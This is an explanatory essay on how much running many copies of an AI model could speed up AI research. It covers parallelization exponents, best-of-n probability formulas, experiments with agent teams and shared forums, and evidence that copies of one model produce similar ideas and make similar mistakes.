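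If λ is 0.4 for the number of copies and research gets the full benefit of their speed, the formula would give a speed-up of 30^0.4 × 30, or about 117 times. The researchers' estimates are much lower, mainly because they expected the copies to have to wait for experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. If the whole 900-fold increase in thinking counts as extra research input, speed-ups of 2 to 20 times correspond to exponents between 0.10 and 0.44.

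Much of the disagreement was over how far the copies could make up for scarce chips by thinking better. They could find mistakes before an experiment ran, stop unpromising runs early or test ideas on smaller models. Researcher 3 thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would make the experimental work ten times faster, while Researcher 1 put the gain at 5%. Some techniques work only on large models, so an idea can fail a small test even though it would have succeeded on a large model. One interviewee repeated Brooks's concern that the copies might create work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code.

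The interviewers spoke to five people they already knew, so the sample is small and unrepresentative. Forethought thought their views best represented researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. But the five knew how time had been spent on their own projects, which the economic data do not include.

### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland asked how much an AI company would lose if it had fewer and slower researchers. They argued that a company with more and faster researchers should gain by a similar factor. They compared three imaginary companies.

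| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading AI company | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. A calendar year seems like 50 years to them, and 10 million chips seem to do only as much work as 200,000 would for a human. Multiplying the chips by the working time gives each company about 10 million chip-years of computing.

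Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should then progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess was about 20 times. To allow for duplicated work, they made the increase in staff much larger between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp than between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. If λ is 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, a fivefold increase in staff in the first has about the same effect as a 50-fold increase in the second.

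The argument assumes that gaining researchers would help as much as losing them would hurt, which Greenblatt and Lifland themselves questioned. AI companies have hired people and bought chips in proportions that suit each other, so extra researchers might help less, just as a farm would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that this mattered much, because computing power for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in twelve years and was still useful.

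A commenter on the post replied that this history doesn't settle the matter, because progress might be limited by the number of experiments researchers can run near the size of the largest models. Total computing power grew enormously, but the largest models grew too, so that number may not have increased. The commenter doubted that researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could build a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The model would use perhaps a thousand times less training computation, a loss he estimated as equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms.

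Other readers objected that SlowCorp looks so ineffective partly because it uses methods designed for a company with more researchers. They argued that a company that had always had plenty of chips and few people would have found better ways to work. One reader thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one, because managing many research groups is hard and a thousand groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

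The thought experiment helps check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would fall far behind but AutomatedCorp would barely pull ahead has to explain why returns diminish so sharply around the present number and speed of researchers. One possible explanation is that large experiments are scarce. The figures of 10 and 20 are in a similar range to the interviewees' estimates, but they are guesses, so they cannot confirm those estimates.

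### How copies differ from extra people

Some causes of a low λ among people, such as time spent on training, would be weaker or absent among copies. A growing human field may also have to hire less able people once it has hired the best, whereas all copies of a model are equally able. In an estimate that only counts researchers, the effect of weaker hires would look like crowding. Bloom and colleagues partly correct for this by weighting researchers by their wages.

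Copies also have no careers to protect. Human scientists sometimes hide unfinished work from rivals, and two groups may race to publish the same result because only the first gets credit. One company could have all its copies share their failures and divide up the problems. Rival companies would still race, though, and each might run thousands of copies on the same idea.

Other differences could make λ lower for copies. Bloom and colleagues expected more duplication if research doubled within a single year than if it grew gradually, because gradual growth gives people time to spread into new areas. A company could double its copies in an afternoon. Copies with the same weights may also prefer the same ideas. In the field with 100 promising ideas, a hundred people choosing independently would cover about 63 of them. If every copy favoured the same ten, a hundred copies would cover only those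 ten, and so would a thousand more.

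## What happens when many copies work on the same hard problem?

If nobody knows how to divide a problem, a laboratory can still give the whole problem to every copy and keep the best answer. The copies may work separately or share their findings. Separate attempts are easier to analyse, because basic probability is enough to calculate how much each extra copy adds.

### Separate attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves the problem, and assume that the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

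P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, at least one of 10,000 copies will almost certainly solve it. But if the solution needs an idea that the model cannot produce, the chance is zero and more copies won't help. A laboratory can't easily tell in advance whether more copies would help, since a thousand failures would be unsurprising whether each copy's chance were one in a million or zero.

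Average success rates can mislead for the same reason. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts across a set of problems might have a 1% chance on each, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never the rest. With a hundred attempts per problem, it would solve about 63% of the problems in the first case and 1% in the second.

Many research tasks have a score instead of a single right answer. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n attempts will on average score

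μ + a(n) × σ

As before, if one attempt stays below some level with probability Φ, all n stay below it with probability Φ^n. The multiplier a(n) is the average of the best attempt under this distribution. It is 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For large n, it grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n).

If a typical attempt scores 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten attempts will score about 123, the best of a hundred about 138, and the best of ten thousand about 158. Raising the best score from 138 to 158 therefore takes 9,900 more attempts. A better model that averaged 158 would be expected to reach that score in a single attempt.

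### Why somebody has to check the answers

Both formulas apply only if somebody can recognise the best attempt. This takes a verifier, which is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite or a measurement. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand copies will produce about one right answer and 999 wrong ones. Without a verifier, picking an answer at random would succeed one time in a thousand, no better than running a single copy.

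An unreliable verifier limits the benefit too. If it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about eleven of the thousand answers will pass, and only one of them will be right. With ten thousand copies, about ten right answers and a hundred wrong ones would pass, so the proportion would be no better.

Scores have a similar problem, because the attempt with the highest score may just have had a lucky measurement. If measurement errors are as large as the real differences between attempts, the winner's real lead over the average is about 71% of what the formula gives. *AIRA₂* (2026), a report from Meta on agents for AI research, lists this among the main obstacles to long searches. The agents choose solutions by their scores on one set of data, and the solutions they choose eventually do worse on new data.

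### Single agents, small teams and one large team

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to a hundred agents working separately, as one team, or as several small teams. The agents worked on twelve tasks, each scored by a program. They wrote fast programs for AI chips, used measurements from wells to locate the source of groundwater contamination, designed a stiff beam, attacked a web browser, and filled gaps in a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language that lets software check each logical step. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that the researchers could run on their own chips. The study took about 95,000 agent-hours.

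For each task, the researchers ran about a hundred separate agents and ten teams of ten. They estimated the result for smaller numbers by averaging over every possible selection of that size. For example, if five agents score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the best of two chosen at random scores 7.1 on average.

Adding more separate agents soon stopped helping much. Depending on the task, twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about a hundred did, and fifty achieved 81% to 100%.

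In the teams, each agent worked on its own machine but could read and write posts on a shared forum. No agent had an assigned role. The table shows five of the tasks, and higher scores are better on all of them.

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean, % of gaps filled | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
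| Groundwater contamination | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Chip program, attention layer | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Chip program, producing tokens | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten agents beat a hundred separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks. Averaged over all twelve, the teams did 27% better. On the last task in the table, almost every attempt failed outright, so the agents had little to share.

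Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks. Ten small teams beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. The single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on every task, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately.

The formula for the best of n attempts helps explain why medium-sized teams do best. If a laboratory divides B agents into teams of k, it gets B/k attempts, and the best of them should score

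μ(k) + a(B/k) × σ(k)

Here μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of scores for a team of k. In the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82, for the best of a hundred. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should reach about 92. The measured scores were 81.5 for the best single agent and 95.1 for the best team. Grouping the agents into teams of ten gives the laboratory fewer attempts to choose from, but it gains more from the higher average. A single team of a hundred produces only one attempt, so its expected score is just the average for teams of that size.

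On nine of the twelve tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether small teams would win, but some of the gains it predicted were far off. For the attention-layer program, it predicted a gain of 0.8%, but the real gain was 40%. The formula assumes that single agents' scores follow a bell curve, which has no ceiling, but their scores on this task bunched up just below a ceiling of about 12. Most of the teams got past it.

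The evidence against very large teams is weaker than the evidence for small ones. Each task had only one or two runs with a hundred agents. The forum also showed those agents only the newest hundred titles and any posts they had not read, while members of small teams saw everything. A better forum might let larger teams work well. The figures for ten teams are also the best of about ten runs, so one exceptional team could raise them a lot.

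Teams helped less when the model was stronger. A model that nearly always does well alone has little to gain from teammates. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and teams led at every budget on only three and tied with separate agents on three others. Separate agents had a small lead on the remaining two, though both groups eventually got the maximum score on one of them, the browser task.

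The researchers also compared the small model with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. A team of ten small-model agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the small model's teams did better on four of eight tasks. In the Lean task, for example, eight teams reached 52.0, while five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 47.9. Many copies of a weaker model can therefore sometimes replace a stronger one, at least where a program can pick out the best result.

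### When sharing makes a problem solvable

In the formula for separate attempts, p, each copy's chance of finishing, stays the same however many copies there are. But if copies share what they find, one copy can start from another's partial success, which raises its chance of finishing.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and goal of each game, then use what it has learned on later levels. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which on its own finished the games in less than 1% of attempts. Newer models do far better, but gains from communication are easier to see with a weak one.

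On the game FT09, a single agent succeeded 9.4% of the time. The formula gives a 26% chance that at least one of three separate agents would succeed, but a team of three that shared a log succeeded in 90% of runs. On another game, LP85, none of 64 single agents succeeded, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Even if each agent alone had a 5% chance on LP85, the chance that at least one of five separate agents would succeed would be 23%.

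Over all 25 games, a team of five finished 8.0% of its attempts, about as many as the best of 33 separate agents. The advantage came from only four games, since neither the teams nor the single agents finished any of the others. Separate agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, because the teams spent part of their effort reading and writing messages.

Park and colleagues then gave four GPT-5.6 Sol agents 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Working as a team, the agents produced a 1,957-byte program. The smallest from an agent working separately was 3,160 bytes, and the smallest earlier human solution the researchers knew of was 2,461 bytes.

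But two agents in contact did no better than two separate agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks in which an agent often cannot tell whether an intermediate step is an improvement. Without a reliable score, an agent may give up a good approach for a teammate's worse one. Tan and colleagues had mixed results even with automatic scores. Before their sessions were first cleared, four agents in contact were 13% ahead of four separate agents on the route puzzle, but slightly behind on the contest puzzle.

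### Dividing a fixed budget among several agents

The experiments so far gave each new agent its own computing power, so they did not test whether several agents do better than one with the same total computing power.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of tasks. They compared a single agent, which was allowed more steps to make up for working alone, with four arrangements of up to four agents. In the first, the agents worked separately and another step joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work. In the third, the agents discussed the problem as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with discussion. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

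| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Computer administration | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so 81% more than a success rate of 35% is about 63%.

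Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, and then a lead agent combines their findings. In the planning game, an agent has to make objects in the right order. For one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made the wall. When a lead agent split the same job among three workers, one researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third did the crafting, although only the crafting was needed. The messages between them used up steps that a single agent could have spent on the task.

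On average, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are partly an exception, because a single agent succeeded on 63% of them and agents discussing as equals did better. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it, so its 45% threshold is a rough guide.

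The arrangement with separate agents did especially badly, reducing success in the planning game from 57% to 17%. This is consistent with the earlier results for separate agents, because Kim and colleagues combined the agents' answers without comparing them, while Wang and colleagues used a scoring program to keep the best.

A team of agents can also appear better because it uses more computing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Anthropic's research product, in which a lead agent sends out helpers, beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, Stanford researchers concluded that most of the advantage of teams comes from extra computing, with some important exceptions. This matters less for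 a laboratory with spare chips, because a single agent often cannot make good use of so many tokens. In Wang and colleagues' network task, giving an agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

### One agent running several experiments

Research also involves managing experiments, and a laboratory could speed this up by letting one agent run several at once. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tried this on five problems taken from AI papers published in 2025. The agent received the data, the scoring program and the older methods from each paper, but not the paper's own method. It had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a better one.

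In the main test, an agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs. In that run, on a problem about explaining predictions from time-series data, it also beat the paper's own method. Doubling the time and budget of the best run for each problem did not help. Even when the researchers told the agent the main idea of the missing method, it usually failed to build a version that worked well. This agent had more trouble carrying out ideas than proposing them, so extra copies that only proposed ideas would not have helped much.

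The researchers then gave the agent a tool for starting several training jobs and checking on them later. Its average score fell from 39% of the published methods' scores to 13%, and it finished 11% of the required experiments, down from 27%. On one problem, it started three jobs, saw empty log files and assumed the jobs had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes and scored zero. On another, it saw an error message but kept checking the job until the same error appeared 22 messages later.

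This test ran each problem only once, compared with three times in the main test, and the agent beat its earlier average on one of the five problems. The numbers are therefore weak evidence, although the logs clearly record how the agent mismanaged its jobs. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, and newer models may manage parallel jobs better.

Doing several tasks at once is easier when each takes seconds. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that answered difficult questions by searching the web. When the agent made three searches or page requests at each step, it got 68% of the answers right and cost $66 per hundred questions. When it made one at a time, it got 66% right, cost $103 and took about two thirds longer. Making five or eight at a time gave worse results than three when the agent could take up to a hundred steps. The agent also used overlapping requests to check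 its sources. In one case, different requests produced contradictory answers, so the agent noticed that a faulty tool had invented a document's contents.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also noticed that their agents kept proposing similar ideas. In more than 20 runs on one problem, about teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones, every method was a variation on the same approach. Attempts this similar are likely to fail together, so the formula for independent attempts would overstate the chance that at least one succeeds.

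### How copies coordinate

The simplest method is a shared log. In Park and colleagues' system, each agent claims a numbered place on a list and describes an approach that nobody else has claimed. It then posts its results, including failures, with enough detail for others to repeat them. Agents are told to adopt another's approach only if it is clearly better, and to keep at least one difference of their own.

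Wang and colleagues' forum had fewer rules, so the agents developed their own habits. They marked posts with words such as WIN and FAIL, and in the groundwater task most teams began announcing experiments before running them. Even so, in two runs the researchers could check in detail, about a third of the announcements were for settings a teammate had already tried. Good solutions spread quickly. In one team of nine, six of the eight other agents copied a new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on a discovery, but in a large team it can leave everyone working on the same solution.

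A lead agent can prevent duplication by giving each worker a different task. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks compared. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn about each other's results only through the lead agent. Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent worked best for financial analysis, probably because the parts of that job are known in advance. In a search for a better program, nobody knows beforehand which parts will matter.

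Leaders also emerged occasionally on the forum, but one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 runs. In a five-agent run on the groundwater task, one agent found a promising region and another took charge eight minutes later. The second agent assigned settings to each teammate, settled a disagreement with a single experiment and told one agent to stop submitting for about fifty minutes. The team finished fourth of ten teams of its size.

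Developers usually have to write the rules for working together into the agents' instructions. For Anthropic's research product, they specified each helper's role and how many to start. In 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to train models to make these decisions instead, by letting them practise in groups and rewarding good results. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did part of this in January 2026 with Kimi K2.5. It trained the lead agent to decide when to start helpers and what work to give them, but kept the helpers' weights fixed. Trammell calls such methods "parallelization technology" and argues that, once researchers are plentiful, progress may depend on how fast these methods improve.

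### Pooling what identical networks learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued that copies have a much better way to share knowledge than writing to one another. In a 2023 BBC interview, he compared them to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

His argument depends on the copies having identical weights. Each copy can study different material and work out how its weights should change, and a central program then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. If one copy computes that a certain weight should rise by 0.04 and another that it should fall by 0.01, both raise it by 0.015. After many such steps, each copy has learned from material that only the others saw. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a connection strength from one brain would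 mean nothing in another. They have to put what they know into sentences, which carry very little information compared with billions of weights.

AI developers already split work among copies when they train models. Each copy runs on one chip or a group of chips and processes different text, and the copies combine their changes after every step. The limit McCandlish and colleagues found on how much data is useful per step applies here too.

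Deployed agents normally do not pool knowledge this way. A post on Wang and colleagues' forum could hold 64,000 characters, enough for a complete program, but teammates who read it got only the text. Cursor, a programming software company, came closer in 2025 with a model that suggests code as people type. It trained the model on whether users accepted the suggestions and released new versions several times a day. But that feedback came from a very large number of short interactions. A research agent may take days to produce one result, and training on a few results may not teach the other copies much.

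### More agents in the same amount of time

In July 2026, Trammell suggested a way to measure directly how much adding agents helps. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. He hoped that keeping the time fixed would separate the effect of this duplication from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

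Wang and colleagues' study comes closest. In it, groups of one to a hundred agents worked for 12 hours on the same tasks, some taken from AI research. But the study includes very few runs with the largest groups.

*Agensh* (2026) tested up to 1,024 agents on rebuilding existing software, which is easier to divide than research. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had six hours to reproduce five programs, and the researchers measured the share of tests that the new versions passed. The average was 19.3% for one agent, 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share was 33.9% for one agent, 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024.

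If the pass rate is a direct measure of progress, 128 times as many agents made progress about 1.5 times as fast. This implies a parallelization exponent of about 0.08, far below the estimates from human research. But the agents probably passed the easy tests first, so the low exponent also reflects the greater difficulty of the remaining tests.

*AIRA₂* reports runs with one, two, four and eight agents on machine-learning tasks over 72 hours. It fits a formula that predicts performance from the number of agents and the time they have. The formula was chosen so that performance levels off as either number grows, so a good fit cannot show that performance would level off with hundreds of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures how many tokens groups of different sizes use to build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight,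 and larger groups used more tokens per agent and in total.

With enough agents, the equipment that tests their work may become the bottleneck. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to write programs for graphics chips. Early on, about five test requests were waiting for each chip, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time because each test reserved a chip while other processors were still preparing the program. After the researchers moved this preparation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same chips. They had not yet tried different numbers of agents, but before these changes, adding more would probably only have made the queue longer.

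## Do copies of one model have the same ideas?

The formulas for separate attempts treat each copy as independent, but copies of one model share knowledge and habits. If one overlooks a possibility, the rest probably will too. A thousand copies may therefore add much less than a thousand different researchers would, unless the laboratory can make the copies differ.

### Where the sameness comes from

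A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. In a step called sampling, a program then picks one at random, so that a token with a probability of 10% is picked one time in ten. Copies with the same weights that have read the same text calculate practically the same probabilities, so at first only the random picks make their texts differ. After that, each copy continues from its own text.

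Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely picks more common. Suppose the first token determines a copy's approach to a problem, and the model gives three approaches probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the three approaches get about 70%, 22% and 7%. But the program adjusts the probabilities for every later token in the same way, so badly chosen words also become more likely.

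Different prompts can change a copy's output more than random sampling can, because they change the text the model uses to calculate its probabilities. A prompt can lead a copy to use knowledge it would otherwise ignore, but it can't supply knowledge that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. Long projects can also make copies diverge, as happened in Cai and colleagues' eight runs, although Garikaparthi and colleagues' agent kept returning to a single approach.

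Tuning narrows the range of answers further. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers usually tune it to give answers that people prefer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which this kind of tuning left answers less varied than training on examples of good answers did.

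### What correlation costs

The cost of this sameness can be worked out by splitting the quality of each attempt into a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. The shared part might be how well the model's favourite approach suits the problem. Let the quality of attempt i be

X_i = μ + σ × (√r × Z + √(1−r) × e_i)

Here μ is the average quality and σ is the standard deviation. Z is the shared part and e_i is the attempt's own part. Both follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The correlation between any two attempts is then r.

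Picking the best attempt means picking the highest e_i, since Z is the same for all of them. Z is as likely to help as to hurt, so over many problems it averages out, and the expected quality of the best of n attempts is

μ + a(n) × σ × √(1−r)

The multiplier a(n) is the same as for independent attempts, so a correlation of r multiplies the expected gain by √(1−r). A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. The table continues the earlier example of attempts that average 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

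| Correlation r | Share of the gain that remains | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 138 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 127 | 141 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 119 | 129 |
| 0.95 | 22% | 108 | 113 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.75, ten thousand attempts do about as well as 23 independent ones.

The σ in this formula is the spread over many problems, including the shared part. The spread among copies working on one problem, which Wang and colleagues measured, already excludes the shared part, so applying the factor to it would count the loss twice.

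### How similar are the ideas?

The studies below measured how often models repeat ideas or mistakes. The results show that the correlation r is above zero, but none of the studies measured its value for research.

The best-known count of repeated research ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics about prompting language models, such as how to make them more accurate. Each request included ten papers picked at random from a relevant set, the titles of the earlier ideas, and an instruction to avoid repeating those ideas.

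To find duplicates, Si and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a pair of lists scores 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 with any earlier idea. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

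Yet when 79 experts reviewed some of the best ideas without knowing who had written them, they rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. An idea can look original to a reviewer who sees it once, even if the model has written it twenty times. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, notes that automatic novelty scores have the same limitation, since a thousand ideas could each score as novel and still follow a handful of templates.

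People would surely have repeated themselves too if Si and colleagues had asked them for 4,000 ideas on one narrow topic. The model they used is also from 2024.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from nine newer models with those behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they found four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, gave a model their titles and abstracts, and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted all the ideas into seven categories by the gap they addressed and seven by the method they used.

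Only 12% of the human ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the ideas from each model. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution of 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. The models were instructed to look for gaps across the papers they had been given, which may have caused part of this difference. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams and had survived experiments and peer review. So the comparison shows that one model covers a narrower range than a whole research community, which is what matters if copies are to replace the community.

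### What the Artificial Hivemind study measured

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests from real conversations that had many possible answers, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

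For comparison, randomly paired answers to the whole set of requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that these pairs score low because they are about different subjects. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers do repeat ideas, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same request. Si and colleagues' count may have the same problem, since their ideas shared a topic and a format, although they chose their threshold after inspecting pairs by hand.

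Newer models' answers are not obviously more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, and answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Of 750 answers about time, 604 compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and the researchers had no human answers to compare with the models'. They tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

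Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, collected metaphors from native and non-native English speakers, then asked three models to write as each of those people, based on details such as age, education and first language. Every group of simulated writers produced less varied metaphors than every group of real ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the variety of people working without AI. The study has not been peer reviewed, and metaphors are very different from research plans.

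### Models also make the same mistakes

Mixing models from several developers may add less variety of ideas than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

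Models from the same company agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a well-written wrong answer tempts people too, and the study didn't compare the models with people. Still, the finding is discouraging for a laboratory that wants to mix the best models.

### A hundred Einsteins

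Trammell compares a hundred Einsteins with an Einstein and a Bohr to illustrate such shared blind spots. Albert Einstein helped start quantum theory but never accepted its claim that chance is a basic part of nature. Niels Bohr defended that claim and argued with him about it for decades.

A second point of view can help a field more than 99 extra copies of the same physicist. Suppose that a field can advance only if somebody takes the right side in a dispute, and that each physicist has a 60% chance of doing so. A hundred copies who all take the same side still have a 60% chance of being right, while two physicists who decide independently have an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) that at least one of them will be right.

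The example exaggerates the problem, because copies of a model do not have to share one opinion. A laboratory can tell half of them to assume that the other side is right, though it is unclear whether they would argue as well as a Bohr who believed it. The example also leaves out routine work, where a hundred Einsteins with the same opinions could still run a hundred experiments.

In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about forecasts that imagine a million copies of him on a server. Sutskever said he did not know how much the copies would add, but he expected diminishing returns because "you want people who think differently rather than the same." He thought today's models are similar because they learn from the same data, and that differences begin to appear in the later stages of training, where companies use different methods. He was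 giving his intuition and offered no measurements.

### Ways to make copies differ

The reply to Trammell and Sutskever is that a laboratory can change a model much more easily than it can change a person. Trammell himself expects AI teams will eventually be able to think more differently from one another than human teams do. He proposes doing this through fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected material, and through continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. He gives no experiment that tests this.

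Separately tuned copies would also lose some advantages of being identical. A chip could no longer use one set of weights for all of them, so each copy would cost more to run. And the copies could not use Hinton's method to pool what they learn once their weights had drifted far apart.

Changing the prompt is a cheaper way to seek variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five wordings of their request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. The answers became more varied, as measured by embeddings. Among answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective wordings. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Some of the added variety was probably in how the answers were worded rather than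 in their ideas.

Dong and Yakura also tried to make their simulated writers' answers more varied. Having the models write in a person's native language and then translate the result into English helped, but the answers were still less varied than any human group's. Raising the temperature also helped up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini went further, at a temperature of 2, but at that setting about one word in seven was gibberish.

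Another method is to assign copies different approaches. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked a model to suggest five broad directions for a task, then divided 150 requests evenly among them. In tests with three models on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, this produced more varied answers than 150 ordinary requests. Adding an instruction to stand out from other likely answers increased the variety further. However, the model chose the directions itself, so the method could not include a direction the model would never think of.

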